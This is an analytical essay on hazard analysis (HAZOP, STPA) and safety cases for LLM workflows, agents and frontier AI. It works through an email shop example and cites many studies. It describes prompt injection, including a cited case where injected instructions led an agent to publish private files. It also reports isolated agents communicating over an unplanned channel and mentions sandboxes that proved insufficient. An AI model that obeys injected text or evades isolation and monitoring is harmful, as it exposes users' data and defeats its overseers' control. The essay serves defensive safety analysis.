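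In a workflow, programmers write the sequence of steps in code, even if a language model performs some of them, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) write that an agent may take a "non-predefined and indefinite set of actions".

Suppose the shop answers its email with a workflow of six steps:

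1. A program fetches an email.
2. The model extracts the customer's name and questions.
3. A program looks up the customer's record.
4. The model drafts a reply.
5. A program checks the draft against the shop's rules, such as a limit on refunds.
6. A program sends the reply.

Each of the six steps is a node. The team chooses four parameters for each step: the content of its output, the recipient of that output, its timing, and its authority to read, change or promise things. With the eleven standard guidewords, this makes 6 × 4 × 11 = 264 cells, which would take about 15 to 30 hours to review at the pace Primatech suggests for chemical plants. Some cells, such as REVERSE timing, have no obvious meaning. Eight of the others might look like this.

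| Step | Guideword and parameter | Deviation | Possible consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | AS WELL AS content | The email contains instructions for the model | A stranger obtains a customer's details | Send replies only to the address on record |
| 2. Extract | OTHER THAN content | The model picks the name of someone the customer mentions | The reply concerns the wrong person | Match the sender's address to the record |
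| 3. Look up | AS WELL AS content | Two customers share a name, and both records come back | The reply reveals one customer's order to the other | Stop unless exactly one record matches |
| 3. Look up | MORE authority | The program's account can also change records | A faulty query overwrites an order | Use a read-only account |
| 4. Draft | PART OF content | The draft answers one of two questions | The customer has to write again | Compare the draft with the list from step 2 |
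| 5. Check | AFTER timing | The check runs after the reply has gone | The shop makes a promise that it can't keep | Make step 6 wait for the result |
| 6. Send | AS WELL AS recipient | Everyone copied on the original email gets the reply | Other people learn about the order | Allow one recipient |
| 6. Send | LATE timing | The reply goes out after the deadline for cancelling | The customer pays for unwanted goods | Pass overdue emails to staff |

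The first row is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that the model will read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating all outside content as hostile and checking the model's output before any tool acts on it.

The workflow divides well into nodes. The steps exist in the code before the analysis and stay the same until someone edits the code or changes the model. The shop can say what each step should do, and the model's two tasks are narrow, like the clinic's summaries. The listed connections also limit what an injected instruction can achieve, because an attacker can change the data passed between steps but can't add a connection. An email that says "delete all orders" might spoil the draft, but the workflow has no step that deletes orders.

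A team can still miss combinations of deviations, as happens in plants. If the lookup returns two records, the draft may mix them. If step 6 also copies in everyone on the original email, the mistake reaches more people than the team would expect from either row alone. But with only five connections, the team can trace such cases end to end.

### When the model chooses the steps

Now suppose the shop replaces the workflow with an agent. It gives the model ten tools, including the lookup and the email tool, and tells it to deal with each email in at most 20 steps. At each step the model can call any of the ten tools, so the number of full-length sequences is

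10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10²⁰

A computer that examined a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all. Shorter runs add about 11% to the total. The figure also counts a £5 refund and a £5,000 refund as the same step, because both use the same tool.

Twenty steps is a realistic length for a run. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25.1 candidate steps and a maximum of 59 across 175 failed runs of multi-agent systems.

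The team can still use each tool as a node, which gives 10 × 4 × 11 = 440 cells. These cells cover mistakes within one call, such as an email to the wrong address or a database account with too much authority. They don't cover whether the agent should have made that call at that moment. In the workflow, step 6 always came after the check, so "send the reply" had one meaning. The agent, however, can send an email before looking up the customer, or read a supplier's contract and then write to a competitor. In both cases the email tool delivers the text it received to the address it received, so its node shows no deviation.

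Tool results also enter the model's context, where they can influence any later call. The 10 tools therefore form 100 ordered pairs, counting repeated calls to the same tool, compared with five connections in the workflow. An eleventh tool would add 21 more pairs.

A team could examine 100 pairs of tools, and it would probably be worth doing. For each pair, the team would ask whether information from the first tool could do harm if it reached the second at any later point in the run. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub case in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Examining the pair "read private file, write public page" would have revealed this risk, however many steps came between the two calls. But some hazards need three or more tools, and a table of pairs can't show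 how the model will choose which tools to call.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, call this a "decomposition mismatch". Component-focused testing assumes that evidence about each part, plus tests of a limited set of interactions, supports a claim about the whole. They write that agent failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents interact, though "often" is their interpretation of the literature and not a measured rate. They also mapped 262 papers and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether a validation stays valid over time.

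### Graphs drawn before a run and after it

Engineers can draw a tool-call graph before the agent runs to record what they intend, showing which calls it may make and what data may pass between them. They can also reconstruct a graph from the logs afterwards, showing which calls the agent made.

The engineers' diagram and the logs are most useful together. Suppose the engineers drew 12 arrows, the logs contain 14, and 10 are in both. The four arrows found only in the logs are connections that nobody planned, and a person can investigate each one. The two found only in the diagram are planned connections that the agent never used, which may mean that a safety check never ran. If the team had only the logs, all 14 arrows would look equally normal. A graph built only from logs fails the third test of a decomposition because it takes each node's intent from the node's behaviour.

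Logs also say little about rare events. If a connection has probability p of appearing in each run, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

so a connection absent from 1,000 runs could still occur in about one run in 333. Ghosh and colleagues published 10,796 traces of NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, each recording the inputs, outputs and tool interactions of one complete run. By this formula, a connection absent from all of them could still occur in about one run in 3,600. But nearly all of those runs were simulated attacks. Only 400 were benign, and 400 runs leave room for a frequency of about one in 133 in ordinary use.

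The reconstruction also depends on what the scaffold records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 184 failures whose logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the cases. An output-only log of the shop's agent would show that it sent a customer's address to a stranger, but might not show the email that prompted the agent to do so.

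Some connections might appear in neither graph. If one agent writes a file to a shared folder and another reads it an hour later, the log contains a write and a read, but no link between them unless somebody matches the file names. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated in July over a channel that was not part of the system's design.

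### Where systems of several agents fail

Many scaffolds divide the work among several agents, each with its own role, such as planning, programming or checking. These roles look like natural nodes. If most failures each happened within a single role, examining each role in turn would find most of them.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known data in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Working with human experts, they analysed 150 records of runs and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. The experts' classifications agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then used a language model to help classify more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks for building such systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes percentages from an earlier version of the study, which used just over 200 records.

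| Kind of failure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system, such as agents that repeat steps or lose the conversation history | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | 23.5% |

About a third of the failures therefore fall between agents. However, the later figures from Cemri and colleagues include 13.2 percentage points for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen in an agent working alone. Without these mismatches, the share is about 19%. A HAZOP of the separate roles could cover many of the remaining failures, though it might not find them. For example, a team can ask in advance what happens if an agent repeats a step or a checker approves a wrong answer. The systems in the study mostly used models from around the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the proportions may differ now.

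*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, puts more weight on interaction. It examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed problems over several rounds, in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. Most failures involved poor correction of errors or a bad process for reaching agreement. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem, and many failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Sometimes the group suppressed a correct minority answer. If two agents are wrong and a third gives up its right answer to agree with them, a test of the third agent alone would find nothing wrong. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often discussion helps.

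*AgentAsk* (2025) instead uses each message from one agent to another as its unit, much as SHARD treats each flow of data as a node. In 824 logs, its annotators found that a single error could pass from message to message until the whole system failed. A team could apply SHARD's guidewords to each kind of message, provided that the designers fixed the kinds in advance.

The list of possible failures also changes with the architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of their failures have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list, because they can only happen when the agents have separate owners, private information or separate computing environments. Three failures on that list, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

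Systems with similar components can fail in very different ways. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) classified the failures of three systems. Incorrect code caused 48% of failures in one system and 46% in another, but none in the third, where missing a critical trace in the data caused 53%. The percentages match samples of only 29, 39 and 19 failures, so the exact shares are uncertain. The contrast still suggests that a team can't reuse one agent system's list of failures for another without rechecking it.

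### Tracing a failure to one step

An earlier step often causes an agent's deviation, and researchers have measured how accurately the cause can be identified after a failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected the 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same task. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 220 new failures with complete records, including what each agent had read.

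| Study | Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The step-level results are wrong in two cases out of three, though guessing would be right only about 4% of the time in a run of 25 steps. The second and third rows also assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy in the second row falls to 59.1% and 26.1%. Complete records help a great deal. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description, the method in the second row found the right step in only 17% of cases. Newer models may do better than those in either study.

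The two studies also define the responsible step differently. Suppose the model in the shop's workflow extracts the wrong order number at step 2, and the check at step 5 should catch the error but doesn't. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 2, because they look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the system could still have recovered until that check failed. Their answer depends on someone having specified that step 5 should catch such errors. Without a written intent for each step, investigators have no agreed way to choose between the two steps.

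*MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in its tests produced no error signal. The system finished normally and gave a plausible but useless answer. A team that relied on error messages to discover which cells it had missed would overlook these failures. When several language models judged the causes of the failures in the tests, they sometimes disagreed, even with identical inputs and definitions.

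### Rules for tool calls

Doshi and colleagues start from the harms they want to prevent rather than from a list of tools. They adapt STPA, a method that treats safety as a control problem, and turn its results into rules that software can enforce on every tool call.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals the appointment. Each tool does what it was built to do, and there is no attacker.

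The analysts first ask who has a stake in the system and what they value. They then define a loss for each value, look for behaviour that could cause that loss, and write a requirement and a rule.

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder and value | The user values privacy | Other attendees value timely news |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear of a change too late |
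| Behaviour | An email contains private details | The agent moves a meeting and doesn't tell them |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies every other attendee |
| Rule | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient | After each change, the next calls must be one email to every attendee |

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers, which block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without confirmation, and send doubtful ones to the user to confirm. They want a separate program to intercept each call before it runs so that the agent can't bypass the rules.

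Checking each call avoids having to examine every sequence. With three tools and 20 steps there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, full-length sequences, but a program that checks each call for private data has to run at most 20 times in any one sequence. If it rejects every call that breaks the rule, no sequence of any length can break the rule, because the first offending call would never run. This argument covers sequences nobody has imagined, which a list of nodes can't do.

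Enforcement also helps a scaffold pass the second test of a decomposition, that influence should travel only along listed connections. The model can still combine everything in its context, but the result can reach the outside world only through calls the program allows, much as a pipe wall confines fluid to the pipe.

Blocking calls works well against AS WELL AS deviations, where the agent makes an unwanted call, but badly against NO deviations, where it omits a needed one. The scaffold can block a private email, but it can't make the model write the email that an attendee needs. To enforce the second rule, the scaffold would have to block all other calls until the emails go out, or send a standard message itself.

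Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, and the second rule then requires it to send emails. If the ban lasted for the rest of the run, the agent could never resolve a clash without breaking one of the two rules. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email as a more flexible alternative.

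The privacy rule also depends on identifying which data are private. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so that every tool labels its data as public or private and its outputs as trustworthy or not. The label "unsure" could trigger a question to the user. If a calendar labels "Dr Patel, 12 pm" as public, the program will let it through. The team therefore still has to recognise what is sensitive, but only once for each kind of data instead of once for each sequence.

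So far the evidence comes from a formal model of the tools and rules, not a working agent. Doshi and colleagues wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, whose software searches every possible run up to a fixed size. The software quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The rules still allowed useful runs, such as moving a meeting and notifying the attendees. The researchers plan to build the program that intercepts real tool calls and to measure how many risky interactions it covers.

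Software can enforce the structure of the hazard analysis too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, and applies STPA to the tool itself. An ordinary program creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe action, so the model can't skip one unnoticed. This guarantees a complete form, but someone still has to check whether the entries are right, as with the worksheets that language models filled in for a chemical plant.

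Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. If such an agent has a tool that runs any command on a computer, a single call can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere. A rule about the order of calls would treat all of this as one "run command" call, so the developer would also need restrictions inside the computer, such as blocking its access to the network.

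Changes to the model are another reason to keep the rules outside it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and recommends retesting any agent after an update. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that the system detect when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. When the shop installs a new model, it has to review the worksheet rows for steps 2 and 4 again. But a program that allows replies only to the address on record will still do so whichever model writes them, as long as the new model can't find another way to send a message.

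## How much can a coverage argument support in a safety case?

Suppose an insurer asks the shop for a safety case before its six-step email workflow goes live. The top claim would be that the workflow is safe enough to answer customers' email. Four smaller claims could support it:

1. The team has identified the hazards.
2. Every hazard on the list has a safeguard.
3. Those safeguards work.
4. The risk that remains from the listed hazards is acceptable.

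The HAZOP worksheet, with its 264 cells, is evidence for claim 1. Claims 2 to 4 concern only the hazards on the list, so the shop could prove all three and still be wrong about the top claim.

### A hazard that isn't on the list

Suppose the team lists 12 hazards, and tests of the safeguards suggest that each hazard has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. The total chance of serious harm from the listed hazards is then at most 12 × 0.0001 = 0.0012, or 0.12% a year.

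Suppose a customer has left a violent partner who still knows the password to her email. She asks where her parcel is, and the workflow replies with her new street address. The content is correct, and the reply goes to the email address on record and arrives on time. Nothing deviates from the design, so the grid has no cell for this hazard unless somebody has written it into the intent. If the hazard has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm each year, the total is 2.12%, nearly 18 times the figure in the safety case. Claims 2 to 4 are still true and their evidence is still sound, so a reader would see no sign that anything was missing.

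Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) allow the same gap in the safety-case templates they wrote at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates are for autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Under them, system-specific safety requirements are complete if they cover all the identified hazardous situations, and the evidence is a table that maps the requirements to each known hazard. An auditor can check every row, but the table omits any hazard that nobody identified. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this step assumes the hazards are "as complete as can be expected", and they treat that assumption in a separate template.

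A doubt about the list also limits confidence in the whole case. Suppose the shop is 95% confident in its safeguards and sees a 20% chance that the list omits a serious hazard, which would make the top claim false. Its confidence in the top claim is then at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75

and at most 0.80. Raising confidence in the safeguards to 99% lifts the lower figure to 0.79, but no amount of testing the safeguards will take it past 0.80. Bloomfield and colleagues include a step for adjusting confidence in this way, but call the method of calculation "very much a research topic" and expect the adjustment to be qualitative in many cases. The 20% is the hard number to justify.

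### Evidence about the process and about the result

Minutes, attendance lists, worksheets and the leader's qualifications are evidence about the process, because they show who examined what, and how. Evidence about the result, which is the list of hazards, includes a comparison with a second team's list (the basis of the two-team estimate), hazards that turn up in simulation, and incidents once the system is running.

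Bloomfield and colleagues argue from both the process and the output of a hazard analysis. They consider the analysis complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced people follow appropriate methods. They then add claims that it identifies all relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. Some of the evidence they suggest for these claims, such as minutes of review meetings, is still about the process, but accident reports and simulation results are evidence about the output. They accept that completeness is generally hard to demonstrate for a qualitative analysis, and ask the team to show that it used all reasonable means to achieve it.

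HAZOP plays a small part in this scheme. To make the requirements for a machine-learning component complete, the team has to understand every way the component could contribute to a hazardous event, and Bloomfield and colleagues write that "a Hazops or similar process could be used" for this. The findings may change the training data or the rewards. For example, if the study shows that missing a cyclist at dusk could cause a crash, the developers can add pictures of cyclists at dusk. In the templates, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest HAZOP for long-term problems, such as a sensor that drifts out of calibration. They don't claim that the guidewords make the result complete.

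Evidence that a process was followed properly can remain true after the result has turned out badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, during which the company saw novel failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. Any record showing that staff had run the earlier evaluations properly would still have been accurate after the company discovered the failures.

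Result evidence is lopsided. A single unlisted failure refutes a claim that the list was complete, whereas a quiet year supports it only weakly.

### Three claims from one worksheet

The shop can draw claims of very different strength from the same HAZOP.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards: "We have identified all the hazards" | Support for all five premises of the coverage argument | One hazard that isn't on the list |
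| Grid: "We examined all deviations of the four listed parameters at the six listed steps" | A worksheet recorded in full, the version of the design that the team used, and the names of those present | A skipped cell, an interpretation of a guideword that nobody discussed, or a diagram that doesn't match the running program |
| Grid with reasons: "We examined those deviations, and here is why we think the lists are adequate" | The same records, plus a separate reason for each list | Anything that defeats the grid claim, or evidence that one of the reasons is wrong |

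The safety case seems to need the claim that all hazards have been identified, but the HAZOP worksheet falls far short of proving it. A proof would require a complete description of the system, its users and everything that can hurt them.

An auditor could check in a day or two whether the team covered every combination of guideword and parameter. Because one combination can produce several deviations, the safer wording is "every combination, as interpreted in the worksheet". Covering every combination doesn't show how many hazards exist, because the team chose which guidewords and parameters to list.

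The grid with reasons does bear on the hazards, and most of the work goes into the reasons. For the nodes, an engineer can have a program list every function that runs and every network connection that opens, then compare this with the diagram. For the parameters, the team can look for cases that its lists would have missed. Suppose it fixes the lists and then collects the next 60 complaints about similar workflows at other shops. If the worksheet already contains the deviation behind all 60, the share of such complaints that it would miss is probably below

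3 ÷ 60 = 5%

If four of them are missing from it, and all four concern a cold or accusing tone, the team has learned that "tone" should be a parameter. This is good evidence about ordinary problems, but it is little evidence about cases like the woman with the violent partner, because such cases are rare and the victim may never learn how she was found.

A reason can also be a stated exclusion. The shop might write that the study covered deviations one at a time and left out harm from correct replies. These exclusions weaken the claim, but they show the insurer what to ask for next.

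### Doubts that remain

Safety-case writers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. If the claim is that all hazards have been identified, an accident caused by an unlisted hazard is a rebutting defeater, and learning that the HAZOP leader also designed the workflow is an undercutting one.

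Experts at two workshops listed defeaters for the templates. One is "Impossible to identify all hazardous events", and the suggested mitigation is to use simulation models to look for potential accident sequences. Another is that completeness is difficult to justify, and the suggestions are to involve a broad range of qualified people and to use simulation. These measures would probably find more hazards, but they would not remove either defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a team may only be able to reduce a defeater's effect, or may have to change the claim to one it can support, and that it must then tell the people who own the risk. They also point out that anyone who distrusts the review panel has reason to distrust the panel's list of doubts.

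In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call for each reasoning step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and for a search for defeaters thorough enough to persuade stakeholders that the case will stand. In a HAZOP, "all hazards identified" doesn't follow from "all cells examined", so the deductive requirement means the writer has to add the premise "and the lists are adequate", which a critic can then challenge.

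Some doubts will remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that in Assurance 2.0 somebody must accept the unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three kinds of remaining doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth, contextual doubt. All four kinds can arise for the shop.

| Doubt | What it concerns | Example in the shop's case |
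|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning holds together | The case goes from "all cells examined" to "all hazards identified" |
| Evidential | The quality of the evidence | The recorder wrote down only the cells with problems |
| Interior | Valid reasoning that is unsound in this use | "Every hazard is a deviation" is false for the woman with the violent partner |
| Contextual | Factors outside the developer's control | Attackers invent a new way to hide instructions in an email |

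Better writing can remove the doubt about whether the argument is deductive, and full recording can remove most of the doubt about the evidence. The other two doubts may never go away, although the shop can monitor the workflow in use and revise the case when the workflow's surroundings change.

Counting doubts has the same problem as counting cells. Goodenough and others proposed a measure, Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of doubts, or "defeaters", in the argument and x is the number resolved. A team that thinks of 10 doubts and resolves 9 reports 9|10. If a colleague then thinks of two more, the score becomes 9|12, although the workflow hasn't changed and the team now understands it better. The measure also doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add.

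### What proposals for frontier AI use in place of guidewords

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that these developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about such cases is still in its early stages.

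The coverage claims in this literature don't appear to rest on guidewords. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit one, claiming "systematic hazard coverage" for its version of probabilistic risk assessment. That method combines the likelihood and severity of chains of events, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. In the AI version, assessors replace HAZOP's nodes with a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, the fields it knows about, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it in its surroundings. They avoid nodes because modern AI systems, unlike most hardware, can't easily be broken into smaller mechanistic parts.

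This scheme has one advantage over a HAZOP grid because it starts from what the system knows and can do. It therefore doesn't need a design intent, and it can include harm from a system that works exactly as planned. For example, a model that accurately explains toxic chemistry to a poisoner shows no deviation in its chemistry, but the scheme would still list "knowledge of chemistry".

The scheme still needs someone to show that its taxonomy lists the right aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the search as "sampling of adjacent hazards", so a finished workbook wouldn't show that assessors had examined every combination of aspects. The final report card adds up only the risks they assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee complete safety, and they recommend an ample buffer in the estimate for unforeseen risks.

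OpenAI has taken a different approach, relying mostly on safeguards and review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and warns that new complexity at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, and exclude deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese press report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Neither press report mentions a guideword study. The vetoes are fairly strong process evidence because they give each reviewer a reason to look hard, but they don't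 help if all the reviewers overlook the same thing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Some layers work against hazards that nobody has listed. If the training cluster has no connection to the internet, the model can't attack an outside website by any method. But this protects only against harm that has to pass through the internet, and only while the barrier holds. OpenAI tests the barrier by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It now also monitors models, because the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxes alone were not enough.

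### Is a limited claim worth making?

Limited claims are useful because other people can check them. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible but still wants "a clear and checkable argument", ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a plan for such checking at OpenAI, in which a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will report its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. No four-month study could confirm that all hazards are identified. Limited claims also make failures easier to investigate. If the shop's workflow harms someone, investigators can tell whether the team skipped a cell, misjudged one, or had no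 cell for the hazard.

Critics reply that readers rarely keep the limits of a coverage claim in mind. The person who signs off the workflow wants to know whether it is safe, and "264 of 264" can look like the answer, since the top claim is on page 1 and the exclusions are on page 40. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases in general. They argue that assessors who want a tractable argument can end up choosing a convenient context, narrower than the one in which the system will operate, and so exclude some risks. A coverage table makes this easier, because the team can fill it by leaving out whatever is hard to write as a cell.

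I think the critics are right about how people read such tables, but their objection applies most strongly to the bare grid claim, which should probably never appear in a safety case without the reasons for the lists. It also matters whether anyone enforces the limits. The shop can state in its top claim that the workflow only answers questions about orders, and its software can enforce that limit by passing everything else to staff, but the maker of a general assistant has no such limit to enforce.
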